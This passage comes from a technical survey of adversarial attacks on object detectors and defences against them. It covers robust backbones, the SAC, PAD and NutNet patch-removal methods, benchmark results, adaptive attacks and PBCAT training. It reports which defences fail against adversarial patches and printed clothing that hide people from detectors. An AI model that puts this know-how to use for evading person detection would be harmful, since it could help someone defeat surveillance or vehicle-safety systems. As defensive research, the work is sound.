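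The evidence is good for these backbones, but three robust models are too few to establish a general rule. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) suggests that backbone size isn't decisive. In its ranking of backbones after five epochs of robust fine-tuning, robust versions of ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 took the top four places, while a larger robust ConvNeXt came 24th when fine-tuned with standard adversarial training. The ranking doesn't cover object detectors, so it is only indirect evidence for detection.

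### How much should the backbone change?

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on VOC with AdamW, trying six learning rates for the robust backbone. A rate of zero freezes the backbone, and a rate of one updates it as fast as the rest of the detector.

| Backbone learning rate, relative to the rest | Clean AP50 | AP50 under label attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| 0.01 | 67.5 | 30.8 |
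| 0.05 | 69.0 | 31.1 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 0.2 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 54.2 | 21.2 |

At the full learning rate, the robust backbone helped very little. A detector that started from ordinary weights, already fine-tuned on clean VOC images, scored 20.0% under attack after training with the same optimiser and learning rate. Adversarially training a detector therefore doesn't guarantee that its backbone stays robust.

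The result for the frozen backbone is the strongest evidence that robustness carries over. The backbone was trained only on ImageNet classification and was not updated during detection training, yet the detector scored 30.0% under attack. The rest of the detector was adversarially trained, so this score isn't due to the backbone alone. Allowing small updates to the backbone improved clean accuracy by about five points and robustness by about two.

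The full learning rate does much less damage with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older optimiser. With SGD, AP50 under attack was 29.0% at the full rate, 31.1% at a tenth of it and 28.8% with the backbone frozen.

### How much does the detection head matter?

Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR produce boxes in very different ways, but they scored similarly under the label attack when they used the same backbone. Scores ranged from 25.2% to 27.7% with the robust ResNet-50 and from 31.7% to 32.4% with the best ConvNeXt-T. The choice of detector also made little difference with an ordinary backbone, so the similarity isn't specific to robust pretraining.

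The differences are larger under the weighted attack. With the robust ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN scored 29.3%, DN-DETR 27.4% and FCOS 24.0%. An attacker will choose whichever attack works best, so the fairest comparison uses each detector's lowest score, which is 27.4% for DN-DETR, 25.5% for Faster R-CNN and 24.0% for FCOS. This 3.4-point range is smaller than the gain from robust pretraining, but the detection head still has some effect.

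Attack transfer results also suggest that the backbone matters. Li and colleagues made perturbations on each adversarially trained detector and tested them on the others. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T scored 55.4% on clean images. It fell to 36.3% under perturbations from FCOS with the same backbone, and to between 41.0% and 42.6% under those from the three ResNet-50 detectors.

For DN-DETR with ResNet-50, the backbone made much less difference. Perturbations from the other two ResNet-50 detectors left it at about 34%, and those from the ConvNeXt-T detectors left it at 35.3% to 35.9%. Attacks transfer more easily between detection heads than between backbones, but the difference is sometimes small.

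A related task shows a similar pattern. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studies models that compare satellite images taken at different times and label what has changed. Attacks succeeded 88.1% of the time on the model used to make them, but on average only 4.4% of the time on other models. The highest transfer rate was 26.6%, between two models with the same type of encoder (the equivalent of a backbone). Attacks in the opposite direction between those two models succeeded only 12.8% of the time, so sharing an encoder type helps attacks transfer but doesn't guarantee that they will.

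Whether robustness carries over matters when defenders build detectors on public backbones. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers attackers who download a public encoder and use it to make adversarial examples for any classifier built on it, even after fine-tuning. The same approach could presumably work against detectors built on a public encoder. A robust public backbone makes each perturbation less effective, but it also gives the attacker a convenient surrogate model.

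Backbones also seem to matter most for resistance to ordinary image degradation. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested GLIP and other vision-language detectors on pixelated, blurred and distorted images, and measured the share of its clean score that each detector kept. Detectors with similar backbones usually kept similar shares, even when their training data and the rest of their design differed. Among those with the large Swin-L backbone, the shares on COCO differed by at most 15 percentage points. The images weren't adversarial, so these results support the general pattern but don't measure adversarial robustness.

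### Why early layers may matter more

Li and colleagues suggest that a small perturbation grows as it passes through the network. A robust backbone can suppress it early, while a robust head receives features that the attack has already distorted.

The experiment used a ResNet-50 classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, split into early and late halves with about the same number of parameters. Adversarially training the early half with the late half frozen gave 38.6% accuracy under attack at 4/255, compared with 9.9% when the late half was trained and the early half frozen. Clean accuracy was also higher when the early half was trained, at 80.6% compared with 76.2%.

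This is good evidence for the explanation within a classifier. But the experiment doesn't include a detection head, and both halves of the classifier would be part of a detector's backbone. It therefore shows that early layers matter, without ruling out that the head matters too.

### Moving computation into the backbone

If the backbone matters more, it should get a larger share of a detector's fixed computing budget. Li and colleagues added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and adversarially trained the larger network on ImageNet. To offset the added computation, they narrowed the heads of Faster R-CNN and FCOS from 256 channels to 192 and cut the encoder in DN-DETR's head from six layers to three.

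Under the label attack on COCO, AP50 rose from 32.4% to 33.3% for Faster R-CNN, from 31.7% to 33.3% for FCOS and from 32.0% to 32.8% for DN-DETR. All three also ran slightly faster. The theoretical amount of computation fell by 19% for Faster R-CNN but rose by 10% for DN-DETR.

The gains are small, and clean AP50 rose by about the same amount, between 1.0 and 1.2 points, so the redesigned models may be better detectors overall. The results show that a defender can shrink the head without losing robustness, but they are weak evidence that moving computation to the backbone improves robustness in particular.

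The recipe also seems to work for panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class and separates individual objects. The usual score, panoptic quality, combines how well the model finds segments with how accurately it outlines them. Under attack at 4/255, PanopticFPN scored 20.6% with the recipe, compared with 15.9% with an earlier defence.

The real gain may be larger, because the earlier defence faced a weaker attack. That attack reduced an undefended model's panoptic quality to 12.3%, while the one Li and colleagues used reduced it to 1.5%. But they didn't train a segmentation model with the same settings and an ordinary backbone, so we can't tell from their result how much of the improvement came from robust pretraining.

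### What robust backbones don't fix

Small objects remain a serious weakness. On COCO's stricter AP, the robust ResNet-50 detectors scored 5.3% to 6.4% on small objects under the label attack, compared with 22.2% to 26.7% on large ones. Robust pretraining added about 1.5 points on small objects. The best redesigned detector reached 9.0%, which would be of little use for detecting distant pedestrians from a car.

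The recipe also still lowers accuracy on clean images substantially. With a ResNet-50 backbone, Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 on COCO is 12.9 points lower than with ordinary training. The robust ConvNeXt-T version scores 6.8 points below the same ordinarily trained ResNet-50 detector, but this gap understates the accuracy lost to robust training if, as is likely, an ordinary ConvNeXt-T detector would score higher than the ResNet-50 one.

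ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are both convolutional, so the results may not apply to detectors with transformer backbones. Results for DN-DETR don't resolve this, because its transformer is in the head rather than the backbone.

All of these attacks also make small changes across the whole image. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reuse the robust backbone in *PBCAT* but warn that training against such noise may work poorly against patches and adversarial clothing.

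### Robust vision-language encoders

Larger robust backbones may come from vision-language models such as CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, point out that many systems now share such encoders, so a weakness in one can spread to everything built on it. A robust encoder could likewise benefit all the systems that use it.

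Two main methods have been used to make image encoders such as CLIP's robust. TeCoA adversarially trains CLIP to keep matching an attacked image with the text for its correct class. FARE trains it to give an attacked image the same features that the original encoder gives the clean one. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found TeCoA more robust on ImageNet and FARE more robust on other datasets, and combined them in an encoder called CARE.

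Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP-type model adversarially from scratch on images and text from the web. They report about 20% better robustness on ImageNet than the previous best models. They also used its encoder to build a model that answers questions about images, and gave that model further adversarial training. It improved by about 20% on question answering and 30% on captioning.

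These are classification and language tasks, and no one seems to have published a test of a robust CLIP encoder inside an object detector. The results from ConvNeXt-T give some reason to expect a benefit, but a detector has to locate objects precisely and find small ones, while a model can caption an image correctly with only rough locations. Yamada and Otani note that the original vision transformer, which many CLIP models use, is also awkward for detection because it produces features at a single low resolution.

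Fine-tuning is another obstacle, as the FROD experiment suggests that an encoder could lose most of its robustness when fine-tuned on clean detection images. A developer could instead try keeping the encoder frozen, using the same kind of swap as the tests of CARE. In those tests, CARE replaced the image encoder in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The developer would make a similar replacement in a detector built on CLIP.

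## Finding and removing patches before detection

A defender can protect a detector without retraining it by removing patches from its input. A separate program searches each image for a patch and erases whatever it finds, and the detector then runs on the altered image. This can also let the detector find objects that a contextual patch would hide without overlapping them.

To find a patch, the program needs a cue, meaning a measurable property that patches have and ordinary parts of a scene lack. The defence fails if an attacker can make a patch that lacks this property and still fools the detector.

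### What gives a patch away

Many early patches looked like coloured noise, so the first methods for finding them measured roughness. Local gradient smoothing (LGS, 2019), as Zhang and colleagues describe it in their study of adversarial clothes, computes how sharply values change between neighbouring pixels and tones down the regions where they change most. Jedi (2023) uses entropy, which is high where a small window contains many different pixel values and low on a plain wall. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, turns the high-entropy areas into a complete mask (the set of pixels to erase), which Jedi then fills in. Both measures can fail on smooth patches, and entropy is also high in leaves or brickwork.

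Two other defences use the detector's internal features, because a patch often has to produce unusually large feature values to override the rest of the image. Zmask (2023) detects over-active features. Feature norm clipping (FNC, 2021) caps the length of the feature vector at every location, without trying to locate the patch.

SAC trains a segmentation network to mark patch pixels, and NAPGuard trains a detector to draw boxes around patches. PAD compares each area with its surroundings. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models trained on ordinary images, which should reproduce patches badly. One of the newest methods, *AntiStyler*, masks pixels with a "random" style and needs no training. It processes 10 to 12 images per second and improves mean AP under attack by 8 to 15 points.

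### One photograph through SAC

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) introduced SAC in *Segment and Complete*. SAC uses a segmentation network to find adversarial patches. The network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and SAC marks every pixel above 0.5. The network first trains on 50,000 images with ready-made patches, then on patches that PGD optimises to fool the network itself, which Liu and colleagues call self adversarial training.

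The marked area will often have gaps, so the next step completes its shape. SAC compares the marks with every possible square of five sizes, from 25 to 125 pixels a side. For a square of side $s$, it counts the pixels $d$ where the marks and the square disagree, and accepts the square if

$$\frac{d}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

SAC starts with a limit of γ = 0.1 and raises it in steps until at least one square qualifies, then erases every square that does. If no square ever qualifies, SAC treats the image as having no patch.

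Suppose the network marks only the top 70 rows of the patch. The true square then differs from the marked area on 3,000 of its 10,000 pixels, a ratio of 0.3. No square qualifies at the limit of 0.1, but the true one does at the next limit, 0.37. A square that starts 30 rows higher also qualifies, because it contains the same marked pixels. SAC erases both squares, including a strip of real street above the patch.

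This caution guarantees that SAC's final mask covers the whole patch if the patch is a square of a listed size and the marked pixels are within γ of it. The guarantee depends on the γ at which the search stops, and it doesn't help if an attacker makes the network miss most of the patch. For other shapes, SAC erases the marked pixels and any accepted squares.

Finally, SAC paints the masked area black and runs the detector. Liu and colleagues found that detectors trained on COCO sometimes mislabel the black square as a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. They suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with random black squares. Nothing can recover an object that the patch completely covered.

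### The same photograph through PAD

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, do not train on patches. They assume that a patch is largely unrelated to its surroundings and differs in image quality from the rest of the photograph.

To measure the relation with the surroundings, PAD slides a window across the photograph and compares it with the windows above, below, left and right. For two windows $A$ and $B$, it computes the mutual information

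$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is how often pixel value $a$ in one window coincides with value $b$ in the other. The result is zero if one window gives no information about the other. The average over the four neighbours becomes the window's value in a heat map.

PAD's published formulas don't quite fit the explanation. A patch unrelated to its surroundings should have low mutual information, but PAD later keeps the areas with the highest heat values. The software may invert the map. Another possibility is that mutual information estimated from a small window is high wherever the pixel values vary a lot, in which case this part of PAD would behave rather like Jedi's entropy.

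The image-quality measure relies on JPEG compression. Recompressing an area at its existing quality changes it very little, while an area with a different compression history changes more. PAD recompresses the whole photograph and makes a second heat map from the squared change at each pixel, averaged over the colour channels.

PAD scales both maps to the same range, averages them and marks the fifth of the pixels with the highest values. It then removes isolated specks from the marked area and fills small holes. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation network, divides the photograph into regions such as the road, a car, a coat and the patch. PAD paints a region black if more than half of it is marked. For example, if 90% of the patch and 20% of the coat are marked, PAD paints only the patch black.

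PAD selects the hottest fifth of the heat map even when a photograph is clean, so it relies on removing specks from that selection to leave the photograph alone. This seems to work on the INRIA Person dataset, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, where PAD lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 by only 0.02 points.

PAD's advantage over SAC is largest on naturalistic patches. Jing and colleagues counted a patch as found if the mask covered at least half of it. For five of six naturalistic patches, SAC found fewer than 2% of the copies in the images, while PAD found 31% to 75%. Both found every copy of DPatch, which looks like noise.

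### Rebuilding the image

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents NutNet, an autoencoder with only about 5,000 parameters. NutNet divides a 416 by 416 pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and rebuilds each one separately. Because the blocks are small, a patch can't be obscured by a large number of ordinary pixels.

An autoencoder trained only on clean images can learn to copy anything, including patches. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues paste random noise onto some training images and train the network to output noise for those images. Their defence, NutNet, erases a pixel if both the pixel's reconstruction error and the average error of its block are high. The block test filters out scattered errors in clean areas, and the pixel test fits the mask to the patch's outline.

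NutNet works against appearing attacks as well as hiding attacks. When patches made detectors report stop signs or people that weren't there, NutNet cut the AP for these false objects from 80.1% to 2.0%. SAC had almost no effect in most of these tests. NutNet increased processing time by about 8%.

*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The method adds noise to the image and has the model remove it twice, once with a text prompt and once without. The two results differ most inside the patch, so the difference gives the mask. The same model then paints new content into the masked area, which avoids SAC's black squares. Kang and colleagues tested the method on image classification and face recognition but not on object detection.

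### Eleven defences on the same images

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted each patch onto people in INRIA Person and COCO images, producing 94,000 images. The attacker knew the detector but not the defence. The table gives AP50 (in per cent) for people under hiding attacks, for the eight defences that locate patches with the cues described above. The last column gives the result for the worst combination of detector and attack.

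| Defence | Cue | Mean AP50 | Lowest AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | Reconstruction error | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Mismatch with surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Pixel gradients | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | Trained segmenter | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Over-active features | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Differences between denoised images | 56.2 | 12.0 |

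The top three defences have mean scores too close to rank, but their worst-case scores are far enough apart to compare, and an attacker can choose the worst case. All of the lowest scores except PAD's came from Deformable DETR, which averaged only 4.6% without a defence.

The top three also differ in speed. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds, and SAC is the fastest at 44 milliseconds.

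Even NutNet doesn't help every detector. YOLOv7 scored 65.1% under attack without a defence and 63.7% with NutNet, so erasing parts of the image did slightly more harm than leaving the patches in. NAPGuard raised YOLOv7's score to 77.7%.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. Most defences that did well on pasted patches also did well here, but several others overtook PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and black them out. A printed patch goes through the same camera and compression as the rest of the scene, so its image quality differs less from its surroundings. Jing and colleagues had expected this difference to be a weaker cue in physical attacks.

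APRICOT, an older set of photographed patches, is too easy to be very informative because its patches rarely worked even without a defence. SAC reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17%, and PAD reduced it to 2.27%.

### Accurate masks don't guarantee protection

Zheng and colleagues found that how accurately a defence locates the patch, which some researchers use to judge defences, is a poor guide to how well it stops attacks. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches far better than any other defence's, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet, whose masks were only average.

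Against AdvPatch, the masks from SAC and NutNet overlapped the true patches about equally, with IoUs of 20.9% and 20.8%. But AP50 for detecting people was 52.4% with SAC and 72.3% with NutNet.

Masks with similar IoU can protect a detector to different degrees, because IoU treats missing part of the patch and erasing part of the background as the same kind of error. A missed piece of the patch may still fool the detector, whereas erasing some background usually does little harm. SAC tends to produce small masks and PAD large ones, which fits their scores on AdvPatch. PAD's mask IoU of 21.4% was no higher than SAC's, but its AP50 was 68.4%.

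### Why naturalistic patches are difficult

Zheng and colleagues tested two attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, that generate natural-looking patches. PAD raised AP50 by 9.7 points against GNAP and 13.4 against DM-NAP, compared with 28 to 37 points against three less natural attacks. SAC gave practically no improvement.

Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency between ordinary and naturalistic patches, contrary to the usual explanation that ordinary patches contain more fine detail, or high frequencies. They then compared the patches using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a classification network. The less natural patches were closer to one another than to the naturalistic ones. A defence that has learned what noisy patches look like may therefore miss a patch that looks like a dog.

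Retraining gives some support to this explanation. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO (a detector with an extra "patch" class) on their more varied patches, and AP50 rose by 15.1 points on average. NAPGuard, for example, rose from 71.4% to 85.7% against DM-NAP. The defences also improved against two attacks left out of the training data, but unevenly. Against one of them, AdvCloak, SAC rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, while Ad-YOLO rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

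Naturalistic patches are hard to remove, but they are also weak attacks. Without a defence, the AP50 for people was 73.5% under GNAP, a naturalistic patch, and 33.9% under the garish AdvPatch, so a defence had much less to recover under GNAP. With NutNet, the scores rose to 80.5% and 72.3%, so an attacker who only wanted to avoid detection would still have done better with AdvPatch in these tests.

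### Attackers who know the defence

All the benchmark scores so far come from attackers who ignored the defence. An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the optimisation, but steps such as "erase if above 0.5" have no useful gradient. The usual solution is to run the real defence on the image but replace those steps with a simple approximation when computing gradients, for example by treating each step's output as equal to its input.

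Liu and colleagues did this for SAC and several older defences. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 on COCO with a 100-by-100-pixel patch.

| Defence | No attack | Attack on the detector only | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Under the adaptive attack, LGS lost nearly all its benefit, while SAC lost almost none, mainly because of self adversarial training. SAC scored 18.7% without that training or shape completion. Adding the training raised this to 40.5%, and shape completion provided the rest of the gain.

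Zheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about SAC, because their adaptive attack bypassed it easily. The two tests used different patches. Liu and colleagues optimised a new patch for each image with PGD, the same method that produced SAC's training patches. Zheng and colleagues used universal patches, optimised with a penalty that makes them smoother, and SAC's network may not recognise these.

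Results from Lin and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their tests on YOLOv3 with SAC, an ordinary AdvPatch reduced AP50 to 45.6%, and an adaptive attack reduced it to 43.7%. They conclude from the adaptive attack that SAC isn't resilient enough, but most of the damage came from the unfamiliar patch, and knowledge of the defence added only about two points.

For their own defence, Lin and colleagues had the attacker minimise

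$$L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\text{Dist}\left(E(x'),x'\right)$$

where $x'$ is the image with the patch, $E(x')$ is NutNet's reconstruction and Dist is the error between them. With a large α, the patch was harder for NutNet to find but barely fooled the detector, and YOLOv2 scored 78.0% even without NutNet. With a small α, the patch cut the undefended score to 52.0%, but NutNet restored it to 78.6%. The gradients of the two terms consistently pointed in conflicting directions, so a small step that helped with one goal hurt the other.

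This is reasonable evidence of a conflict, but the attack could have been stronger. It minimises the reconstruction error, even though the attacker only needs to stay under one of NutNet's two thresholds. A loss that ignored errors below the threshold would leave the attacker more freedom to fool the detector. Zheng and colleagues found NutNet more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than DIFFender.

In the same tests, LGS failed once the attacker added a penalty for rough patches. Jedi and Zmask were more robust, apparently because patches with low entropy or modest feature values are also weaker attacks. But they had less protection to lose, since their mean scores were under 60% even before the attacker adapted.

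PAD was the least affected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the complexity of SAM, which makes it hard for an attacker to optimise through. They similarly attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both explanations are a concern, because the attacks may have failed only because of gradient masking. PAD may also have a simpler weakness. A hiding attack succeeds if the detector misses the person for any reason, so an attacker could try to make PAD black out the wearer along with the patch. PAD already does this by accident with some printed patches.

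### Larger patches and clothing

Even a perfect mask can't restore what the patch covers. Lin and colleagues tested this by enlarging AdvPatch on YOLOv2 and comparing NutNet's results with those for a plain grey square of the same size. They set the patch's height as a fraction of the diagonal of the person's bounding box.

| Patch height | AdvPatch, no defence | AdvPatch, NutNet | Plain grey square |
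|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |

NutNet reduced the patch's effect to about that of a grey square at every size, but a large grey square hides people quite well. For a person whose bounding box is 100 by 300 pixels, the smallest patch covers about 13% of the box and the largest is wider than the box.

FNC doesn't erase anything, but larger patches can still defeat it if they are optimised against it. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Faster R-CNN with AdvPatch. At the standard patch size, AP stayed above 53% even under this adaptive attack, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. At 1.5 times the standard height and width, the adaptive patch removed the benefit entirely. Patches made without knowledge of FNC still left AP above 60% at the larger sizes, so testing without an adaptive attack would not have revealed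 this weakness.

A board larger than a person's body is hard to carry, but clothes cover a similar area. Most defences target only patches, the simplest kind of physical attack, as Li and colleagues point out in their paper on PBCAT, a training method for detectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested nine defences against a printed shirt and trousers. They optimised one set of clothes against only the undefended Faster R-CNN, and another jointly against three versions of the detector: the undefended one, one with FNC, and one that Li, Chen and Hu had adversarially trained against faint ℓ∞ noise of up to 4/255.

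The table gives the percentage of video frames in which the printed clothes hid the wearer. IDBD combines entropy with pixel gradients, APE clips unusual features in suspected patch areas, and UDF adds a trained frame to the image.

| Defence | Clothes made on the undefended detector | Clothes made on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 5.5 | 64.8 |
| IDBD | 25.0 | 69.5 |
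| UDF | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 87.5 |
| APE | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| FNC | 95.3 | 98.4 |

The jointly optimised clothes succeeded in at least 64.8% of frames against every defence, and in more than 80% when seen from directly in front. Their success rates against SAC and NAPGuard were exactly the same as against the undefended detector, as were those of two other sets of clothes. Most likely, the two defences found no patch in any of the frames and passed the images on unchanged.

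The study tested only adversarial training and FNC against adaptive attacks. The other seven defences failed against clothes that Zhang and colleagues had optimised without taking those defences into account, so an attacker who also targeted them could probably do even better. The study didn't include PAD or NutNet, the two defences with the highest means in the benchmark. Like any method that erases what it finds, they would have trouble with these clothes, because removing the clothes leaves little more than a head and hands.

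SAC can also make detection worse when a person wears harmless patterned clothes. For a computer-rendered person wearing a random pattern, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5% without a defence but only 48.5% with SAC. SAC presumably mistook the pattern for a patch and erased much of the person.

The detector trained on faint noise resisted the clothes better than most of the defences built for patches, as long as the attacker had not optimised the texture against it. In the rendered tests, it had an AP of 62.65% against a texture optimised on the undefended detector, whose own AP was 0.03%. When Zhang and colleagues optimised the texture against the trained detector, its AP fell to 5.97%.

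## Training detectors against patches and clothing

Adversarial training on faint image-wide noise gives a detector some protection against patches and clothing, but not enough. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested a Faster R-CNN that Li, Chen and Hu had trained this way, using attacks optimised against that detector. Under AdvPatch, its AP50 for people was 55.5%, compared with 37.0% for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. The training hardly helped against a larger patch that bends with the wearer's T-shirt, under which the two detectors scored 9.6% and 8.9%.

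Zhang and colleagues' tests of printed clothing showed the same weakness. Clothes designed to fool the noise-trained detector hid the wearer from it in 76.6% of frames, compared with 5.5% for clothes designed to fool an undefended detector. Printed patterns are not limited to the few levels by which the training noise changes each pixel value.

Training on patches as large as clothing can make a detector less robust, even to attacks that use clothing. In developing PBCAT, Li and colleagues increased the side of their training patches from 28% to 57% of the diagonal of the object's box, which made the patches wider than a standing person's box. AP50 fell from 78.3% to 63.4% under AdvPatch, from 50.8% to 24.6% under AdvTexture (the repeating clothing pattern) and from 46.2% to 43.6% under AdvCaT (the camouflage pattern).

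Li and colleagues call this training collapse. They guess that such a large patch destroys most of the object's information, leaving the detector too little to learn from, and that the model's limited capacity also contributes. They didn't test either explanation, and a person would still have been partly visible under their training patches, which changed pixel values by at most 64 levels. "Collapse" also seems too strong a term, because the detector kept 63.4% under AdvPatch.

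### Earlier training against patches

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, dealt with the problem of cost. A universal patch takes many steps to optimise, and it goes out of date whenever training changes the model. Their method keeps a collection of stored patches. For each image it picks one, Ξ, improves it with a few attack steps to get ξ, trains the model on ξ, and moves the stored patch part of the way towards it:

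$$\Xi\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi$$

Storing many patches matters because a model can overfit to a single one. An earlier method that stored only one patch gave a classifier of small images 41% accuracy when the attack started from random pixels, but 9% when the attack started from a piece of a photograph. With 1,000 stored patches, accuracy was at least 53% under all four attacks tried.

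Metzen and colleagues also trained a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector. The best version had a mean AP of 38% under attack, compared with 9% for ordinary training. Both had a mean AP of 41% on clean images. But the patch covered only 0.45% of the image and wasn't meant to cover the traffic lights. Without the defence, the attack reduced recall only from 47% to 37%, so much of the drop in AP must have come from false detections of traffic lights. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well the defence would work against clothing that covers a person.

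*Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adds a trained, patterned border around the image and leaves the detector's parameters unchanged. It optimises this frame and a patch against each other. The patch is trained to lower the objectness scores, and the frame is trained to restore the output the detector would give on the clean image. With Faster R-CNN, the frame raised AP under AdvPatch from 49.2% to 69.3%, or to 59.4% when the attacker knew the frame.

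When Li and colleagues retested the frame, AP under attack was only 19.3%, below the 37.3% of their undefended detector. Their test may understate how well the frame works, because clean AP was also only 69.1%, compared with the 89.0% that Yu and colleagues had measured. The frame may not have suited the detector or image format in the retest.

*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) optimised patches against YOLOv10, trained the detector on them, then optimised new patches against the retrained detector, repeating this for several rounds. Detectors trained on all the earlier patches did better than those trained only on the latest ones, but new patches still worked better than plain grey squares. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise, so making new ones for every training step is impractical.

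Bayer and colleagues put patches on only a quarter of the people in the training images. They warn that if patches are too common, the detector may learn that a patch is part of a person and report people who aren't there.

### One training image through PBCAT

PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training) trains the detector on images that combine small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image. The detector starts with the adversarially pre-trained ResNet-50 backbone from Li, Chen and Hu's recipe, so it has some robustness before detection training begins.

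Suppose a training photograph contains a person in a box of 100 by 300 pixels. The trainer has a 50% chance of adding a square patch about 89 pixels wide at a random position near the middle of the box. If the patch were always in the same place in the box, the detector could learn to infer the box's position from the patch. Random placement removes most of that information, although the patch's size still depends on the size of the box. Leaving half the objects without patches helps to preserve accuracy on unpatched objects.

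The trainer divides the patch into 64 sub-patches, each about 11 pixels wide. It computes the gradient of the detection loss with respect to each pixel and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the largest average gradients, where changes should affect the loss most. These cover the same total area as a standard AdvPatch but can be scattered over a region twice as large, leaving parts of the person unaltered between them.

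This selection avoids a slow search for the best patch position. Li and colleagues estimate that an earlier method designed for classifiers would need $nk(1+t)$ passes through a detector for $n$ objects, $k$ attack steps and $t$ candidate positions. Ten objects, five steps and ten positions would take 550 passes, while PBCAT needs one. The estimate is probably too high, because a single pass can update the patches on all ten objects, as it does in PBCAT.

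The trainer then adds noise to the whole image. The complete perturbation is

$$\delta=\delta_p\odot M+\delta_g,\qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty\le\frac{64}{255},\quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty\le\frac{4}{255}$$

where $\delta_p$ is the patch perturbation, $\delta_g$ is the noise, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the chosen sub-patches and 0 elsewhere. The noise covers the whole body, as clothing does, without hiding the person. It also makes the detector less likely to learn a defence that works only against small patches.

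To save time, PBCAT uses FreeAT, in which one backward pass updates the detector, the patches and the noise. It uses each batch eight times and changes the patch values by 8 levels each time, so a value starting at zero can reach the 64-level limit. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training against noise alone. For FCOS and DN-DETR, PBCAT took about 50% longer than training against noise alone.

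### Results on people

Li and colleagues trained the detector on COCO and tested it on people. They tested AdvPatch on INRIA Person photographs and the clothing on computer-rendered people. The attacker had full access to each defended detector. The table gives AP50 in per cent for Faster R-CNN, with the clean scores from INRIA.

| Defence | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
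| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Noise training, ordinary backbone (MTD) | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Noise training, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT scored 29.7 points higher against AdvTexture than the next best defence. None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6.0% against either kind of clothing.

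The clean score on INRIA drops by only 0.8 points. The drop would probably be larger in general use, because INRIA's photographs are easy for the detector and contain only one class of interest. Li and colleagues give no clean score for COCO's 80 classes, where the noise-only recipe lowered Faster R-CNN's clean score by 12.9 points.

### What each part contributes

The next table compares versions of the training on Faster R-CNN, again in AP50.

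| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
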